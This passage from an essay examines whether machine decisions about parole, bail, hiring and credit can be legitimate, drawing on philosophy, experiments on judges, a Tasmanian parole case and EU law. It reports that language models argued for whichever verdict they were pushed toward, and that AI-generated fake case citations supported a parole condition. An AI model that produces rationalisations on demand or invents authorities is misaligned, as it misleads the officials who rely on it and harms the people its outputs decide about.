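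This may understate what public reason can do in parole decisions, where a basic liberty is at stake. Even if shared reasons can't determine the right cut-off, they can rule out some grounds altogether. No prisoner should have to accept that he stays in prison because of his religion, however well it predicts rearrest. But ruling out such grounds requires knowing what the system relied on, and nobody can learn that by inspecting the weights of a large network.

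### Did anyone vote for the rule?

When reasonable people can't agree, they can still vote. Stone and Mittelstadt call this ground for legitimacy democratic authorisation, and it is the one they are most hopeful about. On their account, power is objectionable because it places some people above others, and democracy removes the objection by giving everyone equal influence over the decisions that govern them all. Voting can do this even if it doesn't produce better or fairer results. Wielinga and Buijsman, in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, also argue that the best case for democratic control of AI includes reasons that don't depend on outcomes.

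Citizens can't vote on every design choice, and most know little about machine learning. Stone and Mittelstadt answer with the example of insurance. Legislators decide who may sell it, how much capital a company must hold and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, but they leave each customer's premium to the insurer. Legislators could likewise set limits for automated decisions and leave the technical work to experts. Real democracies give the rich more influence than the poor, but Stone and Mittelstadt think legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect vote can still confer some.

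The insurance model works only if legislators can tell political choices from technical ones, and learned systems make this harder. Suppose a legislature requires the parole authority to use a forecasting tool. If the statute also specifies what the tool predicts, which facts it may not use, and the cut-off score, then only the weights remain to be set, and those are chosen for accuracy. It is fair to say that the voters' representatives approved the rule, even though none of them could recite it. If the statute leaves the cut-off to the vendor, they approved much less of the rule.

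A machine that imitates the board is harder to authorise in this way, because a legislature that adopts it is voting for a moral position that nobody has written down. Legislators don't vote on a human board member's private views either, but they can replace her when her term ends. When engineers retrain the machine on newer verdicts, its position may change without a vote.

A machine does not gain the public's authority by learning from the public. One rule for self-driving cars was trained on the choices of people who happened to visit the Moral Machine website, and those people were not voting. An election gives every citizen a say and tells them what they are deciding.

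The vote also has to come from the right electorate. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the British health service. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls the data protection and medical device rules for any AI used in them. An AI system can therefore have a democratic mandate from one legislature while operating in a service that voters entrusted to another.

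### The argument that some decisions can't be delegated

Even a clear vote by the right electorate would not be enough for some writers. Engin and Hand (2025), in *The Non-Delegable Core*, argue that certain functions of government must stay with people because democratic legitimacy requires it, however capable machines become. Engin and colleagues developed the argument in 2026. The decisions they have in mind determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need a moral judgement in context that nobody can fully specify beforehand. Parole plainly qualifies. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

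1. Power over people is legitimate only if somebody is accountable for it, meaning that they bear responsibility and others can punish, remove or overrule them.
2. Only people, or institutions made up of people, can be accountable in this sense.
3. So the chain of authorisation, which runs from the voters through their representatives to whoever decides, must end in a person.
4. In the gravest decisions, that person must take part in the act of deciding. Designing the system or reviewing its results is not enough.
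5. So no government may delegate these decisions to a machine.

Engin and colleagues note that the argument, unlike Weizenbaum's, doesn't depend on computers lacking wisdom. It would apply even to a machine that judged better than any person. They think better machines make the problem worse, because officials find it harder to question a system that is usually right and so come to defer to it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent people automated notices of welfare debts. Officials gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case shows how effectively a bureaucracy can use a computer system to obscure who is responsible. It is weaker evidence that nobody was responsible, because the commission did trace responsibility to people. Robodebt also used a crude formula chosen by officials, not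 a machine-learning system.

Engin and colleagues answer the suggestion that a second machine could check the first by saying that this lengthens the chain without ending it in anyone. They concede that machines may be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect, but say that this improves the decisions without supplying someone to answer for them. Both replies are good if the premises are true. Some familiar institutions put the premises in doubt:

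| Arrangement | Does a person weigh this individual's case? | Who answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Board that votes in secret | Yes, several people do | The board as a body |
| Draft lottery | No | The government that set it up |
| Mandatory sentence | Only on whether he is guilty | The legislators who passed it |
| Learned system with the final say | No | Whoever adopted it, if the law says so |

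Committees pose the mildest challenge. If a board refuses parole by three votes to two in a secret ballot, no single person made the decision, and each member can suggest that she voted the other way. Engin and colleagues can accept this because they allow an institution to be accountable. Juries are harder to fit, because jurors in England and America exercise coercive power in a grave matter, yet nobody may punish them for their verdict, and an acquittal usually stands even if plainly wrong. So the accountability that legitimacy requires must at least be looser than the first premise implies.

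Lotteries challenge the fourth premise. In December 1969 American officials drew capsules containing birth dates to set the order in which young men would be drafted during the Vietnam War. September 14 was drawn first. The draw was coercive, and its consequences were irreversible for some men, but nobody decided that men born on that day should go first. The draw was meant to prevent anyone from making that decision. One can object to the war, or to any draft, without thinking that an official should have picked the men personally.

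Defenders of the argument can reply that refusing parole involves a judgement about the prisoner, while choosing people by lottery involves no judgement about them. Lotteries suit cases in which nobody has a better claim than anybody else. This reply is fair, but it gives up part of the original position, which counted coercive or irreversible decisions as non-delegable whether or not they need moral judgement.

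Mandatory sentences call for moral judgement, but the law takes much of it away from the judge. If a statute sets a minimum of ten years for an offence, a judge who thinks five would be just must still impose ten. Engin and colleagues deny that writing a rule is the same as making the decisions under it, because the people who write a rule can't foresee every case. That objection would also count against mandatory minimums. Many critics of these sentences would welcome that conclusion, but anyone who thinks a legislature may fix a sentence in advance has to accept that people can sometimes exercise their authority through a rule.

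Legislators can read a statute before they vote on it, which is an important difference from a learned rule. This is a reason to distrust rules that nobody has read, but not a reason to require a person at every decision. Having a person sign whatever an unreadable rule produced wouldn't address the concern.

The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that somebody must answer for the choice to use a machine and for what it does, and that the law should specify who before anything goes wrong. Engin and colleagues add that this responsibility includes watching for harm that shows only across many decisions, as when each refusal looks defensible but prisoners with distant families are hardly ever released. Whether a person must also make each decision depends on the kind of decision. The case for requiring this is strongest when the question is what someone deserves, because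 nobody can write down the answer to that in advance.

### What people accept

Psychologists have mostly found that people don't want machines to make decisions of this kind. The best-known experiments are in Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, which asked Americans and Canadians online how permissible it was for a person or a machine to decide. In the parole experiment, 240 participants read that the decision involves the convict's remorse, record and chance of reoffending, and the victims' emotional testimony. Some then rated a committee of legal and mental health experts and community representatives, and the others rated a government supercomputer called CompNet. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average permissibility rating was 3.42 for the committee and 1.80 for CompNet.

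The gap appeared in other settings too. Participants rated a human driver 4.33 and a computer 2.80 for making life-and-death decisions on the road. When they read that a child had died after risky surgery, they rated the doctor who had chosen to operate 2.81 and a computer that had made the same choice 1.91. The aversion persisted in further studies where the decision turned out well, so it isn't only a fear of bad results.

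Bigman and Gray think people are averse to machines making moral decisions partly because they don't see machines as having a full mind. Participants rated CompNet at 1.20 out of 5 for the capacity to feel and the committee at 3.70, and ratings of mind statistically accounted for some of the difference in how permissible participants thought it was for each to decide. But making a machine seem more able to feel did not reduce the aversion, which counts against that explanation. The parole comparison was also uneven, because the committee included relevant experts while CompNet was a general-purpose computer with no record in parole. A sensible person might reject CompNet for that reason alone.

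Limiting the machine to giving advice reduced the aversion. This fits with a 2018 Pew survey, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), in which 42% of Americans found risk scores for people up for parole acceptable and 56% did not. It also fits with the 2025 interviews by Keswani and colleagues, in which most people wanted humans to oversee any AI that helped to allocate kidneys. But Landes and colleagues found in 2026 that AI advice was as persuasive as human advice, so what people say they would permit may be a poor guide to how far they would defer in practice.

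People also demand more accuracy from machines than from officials. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) describe a representative German survey in which respondents thought human experts get 20–30% of predictions about reoffending or unpaid loans wrong, but wanted machines to get fewer than 10% wrong. COMPAS, which is about 68% accurate, would fall far short of that standard. Bonnefon and colleagues think the respondents probably underestimated how often the experts err, so many might accept less accurate machines if they knew the true figure.

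A legislature has reason to consult such findings, because imposing a machine that most of the public rejects weakens its claim to speak for them. But a survey can't authorise or forbid a parole machine. Respondents spend a few minutes answering questions about a short description, with nothing at stake, and the result binds nobody. An average also hides disagreement between groups. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports a 2024 American study in which people generally preferred human judges to AI ones, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Bonnefon and colleagues find the same pattern elsewhere, and suggest that people who fear biased officials are willing to take a chance on a machine.

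Unlike the majority, those people have experience of the officials, which is a reason to give their views particular weight. But they may know less about the machine. A Black defendant who would rather face a computer than a prejudiced judge might reconsider after learning that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants.

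## Reasons, appeals and human review

A defendant choosing between a judge he fears and a program he knows nothing about would want to know how each reaches its decisions. Hardly anyone gets that choice, but an institution with power over people may still owe them the reasons for its decision, a hearing, someone answerable for the result, and contestability, meaning a real ability to challenge the decision and have it changed.

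These safeguards are of little use separately. Suppose the parole authority refuses the prisoner because his file wrongly lists an assault committed last year by another man with the same surname. If the letter gives no reason beyond "risk too high", he can't tell what to dispute. If it mentions the assault but nobody will hear him, he knows what the mistake is but can't get it corrected. A clerk might hear him out but have no power to reopen the case. And if the authority blames the vendor, the vendor blames the prison's records and the prison sends him back to the authority, he can prove the mistake and still find nobody who has to correct it.

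Creel and Hellman (2022) write in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that explaining decisions to job and loan applicants helps to keep out improper grounds, such as race, and shows applicants what they could improve. Explanations also expose false data, as when a lender tells Jane Doe that it refused her because of a bankruptcy she never had. A hearing, unlike an explanation, lets applicants raise any facts that nobody thought to record.

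### Explanations for the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people who govern through opaque computer systems owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, but also to the person a decision affects. Most arguments for explanation start from that person instead. He reasons that power over others is legitimate only if the right people hold it and follow rules that limit how they use it. The community that authorises the power must be able to tell whether it meets these conditions, and it can't tell unless the people in power can explain how they reach their decisions.

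Lazar illustrates the middle step with a town that appoints a hundred litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter that she didn't drop, and she cannot tell a real constable from an impostor. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

Lazar's example of the constables may show less than he needs. A badge would show the public that the constables were authorised, and a legislature's open adoption of a parole machine already does the same for the machine. But the public still can't see how the machine decides. To show why this matters, Lazar has to rely on the other half of his argument, that people can't hold officials to rules unless they can check whether the officials follow them. This seems sound, and it applies directly to the machine.

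Lazar thinks citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what data it learned from, whether a trivial change to a file would reverse the result, and who chose the system and on whose authority. He doesn't ask for an account of the weights. Officials needn't explain every decision, but they must be able to explain any of them on demand, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow. Nobody needed to understand machine learning to see what was wrong in the Robodebt affair. The important discovery was that the scheme averaged people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it was not entitled to apply.

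From an explanation aimed at citizens, the public could learn everything it needs to know about the parole machine while the prisoner never hears about the other man's assault. Lazar treats his argument as complementary to the individual right to explanation that the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has defended, and a system can satisfy one claim without satisfying the other. If a machine that nobody authorised correctly refuses parole to a dangerous man, his fellow citizens have grounds for complaint even though he may have little to complain about himself.

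People who care most about results will object that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, and that patients can usually trust their doctors because both want the same thing. People often have no such assurance about those who hold power over them. For example, nobody can observe whether a defendant in jail would have offended if the judge had released him. Lazar goes too far when he adds that randomised trials are inconceivable there, because researchers in Wisconsin have run one with bail judges. But their trial tested how risk scores affected the judges' decisions, and couldn't show what any particular jailed defendant would have done.

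Some also defend secrecy on the grounds that people who know how a system works can game it. Lazar answers that officials can explain such a system in confidence to elected representatives, as armed forces do with their operations. That may satisfy the public's claim to an explanation, but it doesn't help the prisoner. He needs to know about the assault in his file, and knowing about it wouldn't help him game the system.

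Lazar argues that how an authority reached a refusal matters even if the refusal was right. A justification shows only that an act was permissible, not how it came about or whether the people responsible had any right to do it. He adds that people may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified, and the authority therefore has no justification to give.

### Opaque machines and opaque people

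Human minds are opaque too. In the war-crimes experiment, the officer's remorse influenced the judges, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. If legitimacy required a true account of what caused each verdict, human courts would probably lack it too.

Lazar thinks this is too pessimistic about human reason, but his better reply doesn't depend on that. A court can show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it gave, whether it treated like cases alike and who had the authority to decide. People can check all of this without knowing what the judge was thinking.

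Barocas and colleagues argue that learned systems mostly replace institutions. If they are right, the reply is even stronger. Institutions require stated reasons and appeals partly because individuals are opaque, so it would be odd to cite that opacity as a reason to drop those safeguards.

Having to state reasons can restrain people even when the reasons they give don't reveal what moved them. A parole board member who dislikes a prisoner's face can't give that as her reason for refusing him parole. She has to find a ground that the law accepts, persuade her colleagues of it, and record it where a court may read it. Often she will manage, but sometimes the file contains no such ground and the board releases him.

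This reply also helps defenders of machines. If a board member's private motives don't matter so long as the procedure is sound, a network's weights shouldn't matter either, provided the institution applies the same procedure to it. The argument then depends largely on whether having to give reasons restrains a machine as it restrains the board member.

### When a language model writes the reasons

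Older risk tools produce a number or a category, which nobody could mistake for a reason, but a language model can produce a page of polite, well-organised reasons along with its verdict.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that having to give reasons may only weakly constrain a system's verdict. GPT-4o defended the same ruling in the war-crimes appeal with whichever legal theory Posner and Saran asked for, and the models in Kim and Flanigan's study often argued for whichever moral verdict they were pressured towards. The board member sometimes cannot find acceptable grounds for a decision, but a system that can write a respectable case for either answer will rarely have that difficulty.

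Newer models may do better, and the standard set by human judges is not very high, since a few judges in the war-crimes experiment gave reasons that contradicted their own rulings.

Machines do have one advantage over a board. Anybody with access can run the same case again, whereas a board's members would remember it. Suppose the model refuses the prisoner, and the letter gives his lack of housing as the reason. The authority's staff add a confirmed tenancy to the file and run it 100 times. If the model still refuses him 95 times, his housing did not decide the matter. They then restore the original file, delete a paragraph about his father's convictions, and run it another 100 times. If the refusals drop to ten, the staff have found an influence that the letter left out. (These figures are invented.)

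Lazar recommends comparisons of this kind, which hold the relevant facts constant and change a fact that shouldn't matter. He warns that they work poorly for race, because a system can infer a person's race from other facts in the file, so deleting or changing the entry for race proves little.

Whether the model's letter gives the prisoner what the authority owes him depends largely on what happens when he answers it. Suppose he proves that he has a flat. The authority runs the file again and sends a second letter refusing him because he has no job. He finds a job, and a third letter cites his temper. Each letter might be well argued, and this could continue until his sentence ends. The reasons are useful to him only if the authority adopts them as its own and withdraws the refusal when they fail, unless a person can defend it on another ground that he has had a chance to answer. The same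 should apply to a human board that kept changing its reasons.

### The same mistake everywhere

An appeal can also fail because it leads back to the same error. Creel and Hellman study this problem among employers and lenders. They begin by arguing that an isolated arbitrary rejection usually doesn't wrong the person rejected.

Creel and Hellman have in mind decisions that don't serve even the decision-maker's own aims, such as a coach choosing runners by the colour of their shoes. An employer who hires that way is foolish, but applicants have no general right that private employers choose sensibly. Creel and Hellman make an exception for criminal justice, where the stakes are so high that the state has a duty to be accurate.

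Learned systems easily pick up foolish rules, because a pattern can hold in the training data and nowhere else. Creel and Hellman describe a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans. It had learned to recognise the word PORTABLE, which the ambulance scanner stamped on its images. The word predicted pneumonia because patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance. If the few graduates of Williams College in a hiring dataset happened to be poor employees, a program might likewise reject every applicant who went there.

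A screening program that wrongly rejects people does more harm when many employers use it, because the same person can be rejected everywhere. By 2021, more than a third of the hundred largest American companies used the same provider to screen candidates. Suppose that 100,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and that each employer has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting any one of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, on average only one person will be rejected by all five. If all five use one system that gives the same answer each time, about 10,000 will be.

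| Employers that wrongly reject the applicant | Applicants affected, five independent employers | Applicants affected, one shared system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| One | 32,805 | 0 |
| Two | 7,290 | 0 |
| Three | 810 | 0 |
| Four | 45 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 10,000 |

Both columns contain 50,000 wrongful rejections, so an employer comparing error rates would see no difference. Most applicants do better under the shared system, since 90,000 of them are never wrongly rejected. But a person usually needs only one job. Someone wrongly rejected by two employers still has three chances, whereas the shared system leaves 10,000 qualified people with none. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting a person out of a large part of working life requires a justification, and that a rule which serves nobody's aims can't provide one. They think even a rule that does serve the employers' aims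 might not justify so much harm.

Real employers share prejudices, so their errors aren't independent, and all five would wrongly reject the same person more often than once in 100,000 times. Splitting the market between vendors would help. With two systems that err independently, all five employers would wrongly reject the same person once in a hundred times. But Creel and Hellman warn that rival companies often train on the same few datasets and may end up rejecting the same people. They therefore propose building some randomness into the systems, so that a person whom one employer rejects has a real chance with the next. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for reasons, because some applicants would lose a job partly by chance, though many people regard lotteries as fair.

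A prisoner is in a worse position than a job applicant because he has only one parole authority to apply to, though he can apply again. If a board has a 10% chance each year of wrongly refusing a suitable man, and its mistakes are independent, it will refuse him three years running once in 1,000 times. An unchanged machine with the same error rate, reading an unchanged file, will do so once in ten. Boards read their own earlier refusals, so their mistakes are not fully independent and their true figure lies somewhere in between. Still, asking the same machine to look again is a weak form of appeal. The prisoner needs a reviewer who could make different mistakes, which in practice usually means a person.

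### What judges do with risk scores

Human review helps only if the reviewer does something useful with the system's output. The best evidence comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person is released without payment or must post cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse a randomised trial there of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that also recommends a decision. The judge received the tool's advice only in randomly selected cases.

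According to Dyevre, judges who saw the advice followed it 70% of the time. Across the trial's 1,891 cases, the advice made no significant difference to how often judges were too lenient or too harsh, measured by who went on to reoffend. Preliminary results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) had shown little overall effect on the judges' decisions.

A judge who never looked at the recommendation would also agree with it in many cases, so the 70% does not show that the judges deferred to the tool. Since the errors hardly changed, most of the judges were probably doing what they would have done anyway. That may have been fortunate for the defendants, because Dyevre reports that the tool's recommendations alone were less accurate than the judges' decisions and would have led to cash bail for more people who wouldn't have reoffended.

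Recommendations seem to matter more in close cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the prediction behind it stayed the same, so the judges weren't simply learning something new about the defendant.

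Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation shields judges from some of the blame for their mistakes. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that the system advised it. Moor's layoff spokesman makes a similar excuse, but the judge might not have made the decision without it. She is supposed to answer for the outcome, yet she takes more risks because she expects less blame. Whether that is bad depends on the case, since fear of blame also leads judges to jail people unnecessarily.

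In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. They also found that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. According to Dyevre, the better judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances, while the worse ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which predicts misconduct poorly. This explanation is tentative because the study covered only 62 judges, but it suggests that human review is a skill most of the judges in that court lacked.

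Publicity doesn't seem to give judges this skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed.

These bail studies count a departure from the forecast as a mistake if the forecast was right, which is reasonable for bail but not for sentencing. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts that when Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing, higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. Young people do reoffend more, but many of us also think they are less to blame, and a judge who departs from the score for that reason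 is using judgement that a forecast leaves out. But Dyevre notes that the Virginia judges also departed from the advice by race, giving Black defendants longer sentences. An institution can't easily let judges depart from a score out of mercy while preventing them from doing so out of prejudice.

The promised gains in public safety didn't appear in Virginia, and judges used the scores less over time. Dyevre is therefore less worried that officials will come to defer to machines without thinking. The evidence does suggest that judges, at least, don't inevitably defer. But almost all of it concerns simple tools and American judges, who have secure standing and are used to making up their own minds. Dyevre could find only one advanced machine-learning system in real use for forecasting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. An official who has a daily quota and receives a persuasive page of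 prose might behave quite differently.

### The Tasmanian parole board

A case from Australia shows how reasons written with AI can get past the people meant to check them. Susan Neill-Fraser served 13 years in prison for murdering her partner and has always maintained her innocence. The Parole Board of Tasmania released her in 2022. In December 2024, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *We're fighting Tasmania's parole board gag on free speech*, the board banned her from telling any media outlet that she was innocent or wrongly convicted. It widened the ban in 2025 to cover statements made through other people.

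She challenged the condition in the Supreme Court of Tasmania. The Queenslander's *Murderer's 'gag order' lifted after AI error discovered* (2026) reports that the court heard the board had relied on a "rationale document" by its secretary, which supported the ban by citing earlier cases of similar conditions elsewhere. Those cases did not exist. They were "AI hallucinations", plausible falsehoods of the kind that language models generate. The board withdrew the condition in August 2026, and on 15 September Justice Stephen Estcourt formally lifted it because the board had made it without procedural fairness and because it was legally unreasonable and uncertain. He might therefore have lifted it even if every citation had been real.

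People, not a machine, made this decision, and they were formally in control at every step. An official presented the document, and the board members used their legal power to adopt the condition. But nobody at the board seems to have looked up the cases, which would have taken minutes, and Neill-Fraser lived under the ban for about twenty months.

Her legal challenge exposed the error. She had a strong motive to examine the board's reasons, and she had lawyers. The written reasons also helped, because her lawyers could look up the citation and find that it was false. With only a score, they would have had nothing to check. A prisoner without a lawyer would probably have had to live with the condition. So the case supports giving people written reasons, even fallible ones, but only together with the means to contest them.

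It is less clear who will be held responsible for it. The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* quotes the state's attorney-general, Guy Barnett, as saying that the government had no role in the board's decisions and that he would ask its chair for an explanation. The government has since commissioned the firm KordaMentha to review the board. Carolino (2026), in *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance*, reports that the review will cover any unreliable AI material presented to the board, but that the reviewer is not allowed to decide whether any individual breached a duty. The review had not reported by late October. It may well improve the board's procedures, but another body would have to hold any individual responsible.

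### When a signature counts

The Tasmanian board adopted the condition, but its members probably didn't judge the argument for it. A signature keeps a judgement human if the person signing would have refused to sign a bad decision. Besides the legal power to refuse, the reviewer needs the file as well as the system's summary of it, enough time to read it, and the freedom to disagree without suffering for it. Someone who must clear 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which isn't enough to notice that an assault recorded in the file was committed by another prisoner.

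One way to test whether reviewers are using their own judgement is to mix into their work some closed cases with faults deliberately added, such as a reversed recommendation or a court case that doesn't exist. A reviewer who approves these as readily as the rest isn't checking them. This would be more informative than counting disagreements, because a reviewer who agrees with the system 98% of the time may be reading every page and finding little wrong, while many of the bail judges departed from the advice and did no better than chance.

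A reviewer who signs without reading is still answerable for the result and for not having looked, and the manager who allowed eight minutes for the review is answerable too. An institution can therefore have someone to blame for every decision even when no person made the judgement. A reviewer can reasonably accept the forecast of an 18% risk without redoing the calculation, but she still has to decide whether 18% is too high and whether the prisoner has served long enough. If the only reason she can give him is that the system recommended refusal, she has not judged either question.

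## What the law allows

European Union law restricts decisions in which no person takes part, so it matters legally whether a reviewer has judged anything. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement.

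Article 22 protects human decision-making, but it lets an organisation automate such a decision completely if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. The person must then be able to bring in a human, state their point of view and contest the decision.

The easiest way to comply in form only is to have somebody sign off on the machine's decision. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, organisations can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement, and a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer with eight minutes per file may have both and still not notice that an assault recorded in one person's file belongs in someone else's.

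Parole falls outside the GDPR. A separate directive from 2016 covers authorities that carry out criminal penalties, with a similar ban and a similar exception for decisions that a law authorises. Data protection law would therefore allow a parliament to let a machine decide parole, as long as a refused prisoner could get a person to intervene. Human rights law might still require a court hearing. These rules do not reflect Engin and Hand's view that some decisions must stay with people, whatever the legislature votes for.

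Britain has moved further from a ban. It has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. These allow most fully automated decisions by default, provided that people are told about them and can contest them before a human.

### When a score counts as a decision

Many institutions buy a score from another company and make the decision themselves, so it was unclear whether Article 22 covered the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it disclosed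 her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions.

The court held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, and people don't have to invoke the prohibition individually. If the court had ruled otherwise, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

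The ruling is valuable because it applies according to what determined the outcome, regardless of who formally made the decision. But it is hard to tell when somebody draws strongly on a score. In an invented example, 1,000 loan applicants have low scores. A loan officer who saw only their files would refuse 700 of them. With the scores in front of her, she refuses the same 700 and another 250. She agrees with the score 95% of the time, but seeing it changed the outcome for only a quarter of the applicants. The rate of agreement therefore exaggerates the score's influence, even though it resembles the finding about the banks. A bank could also try to avoid the ruling by having its staff approve a few low scorers each month and record an extra reason for every refusal.

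### What counts as an explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU had to interpret that phrase. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and said that trade secrecy protected the rest.

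The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied. She must be able to understand which of her data it used and how. A formula wouldn't be enough, since few people could follow it, nor would a detailed account of every step. The court suggested that the firm might tell her how far different data would have changed the result. It also said that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

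The right exists mainly so that people can contest decisions, so the explanation must describe how the decision was actually made. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that the firm had given CK a false account, because the information it gave her showed very good credit. An expert there thought she needed the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. She could have checked the explanation against these, but most people couldn't have understood them. The CJEU gave priority to intelligibility. Where a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the protected information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

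An explanation can meet this standard and still be of little use. "You would have passed if you were ten years older" is short, clear and possibly true, though it would at least alert CK to a possible age discrimination claim. A letter written by a language model is a harder case because it can be easy to understand without describing what produced the verdict.

The right to an explanation is certain only for decisions that Article 22 covers, so a company that adds a human to the process may escape both the ban on solely automated decisions and the duty to explain. If that human merely follows the score, the applicant may be worse off than if the company had admitted that a machine decided.

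### Bans and duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 limits what institutions may count against people, as well as who decides. Its ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personality. Organisations may not use such ratings to treat people worse in an unrelated part of life, or out of proportion to what they did. This is close to the idea of desert. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) cites two examples from the European Commission's guidelines: a tax authority that chooses returns to inspect partly by taxpayers' social habits, and a life insurer that sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank. As in the SCHUFA ruling, it makes no difference if another organisation produced the score.

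The word "unrelated" is a weak point, because an insurer could argue that any fact which predicts claims is related to insurance, as American insurers did when defending their use of credit scores. According to Wiggin, another law firm, the guidelines also give examples of scoring by variables with "no apparent connection" to the purpose of the scoring, which suggests that a variable's predictive power alone won't be enough to justify its use. But a company could then comply by inventing a plausible explanation for each variable.

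The Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. Wiggin gives the example of police who predict crime from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban protects people from being treated as criminals because they share traits with criminals. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban is limited. Systems may still support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime. Parole tools also appear to be allowed, even though "profiling" covers any automated evaluation of a person, which might seem to include a tool that counts convictions. The Act elsewhere lists tools for assessing the risk of reoffending among those it permits under conditions. An agency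 could try to avoid the ban by adding one solid fact to a forecast that still depends almost entirely on profiling or an assessment of personality.

Those conditions apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit, policing and the courts. Developers must test and document these systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Institutions must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene. Article 86 partly fills the gap in the GDPR by letting people ask what role a high-risk system played in a serious decision, even if a human made the final choice.

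An institution can satisfy the duty of oversight by appointing a trained official who has the power to intervene but never uses it. A developer may also try to avoid the Act's duties by describing its product as preparatory, since some systems that don't materially influence a decision are exempt. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, but a company selling software that summarises case files might be tempted to claim it. A summary that leaves out a prisoner's plans for life after release can determine the outcome of his case before an official considers it. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a separate section on how human involvement affects a system's classification.

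These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports. For systems built into products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The bans on social scoring and crime prediction have applied since February 2025.

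### Risk scores in American courts

The leading American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret, and that they reflected the risk of a group rather than his own.

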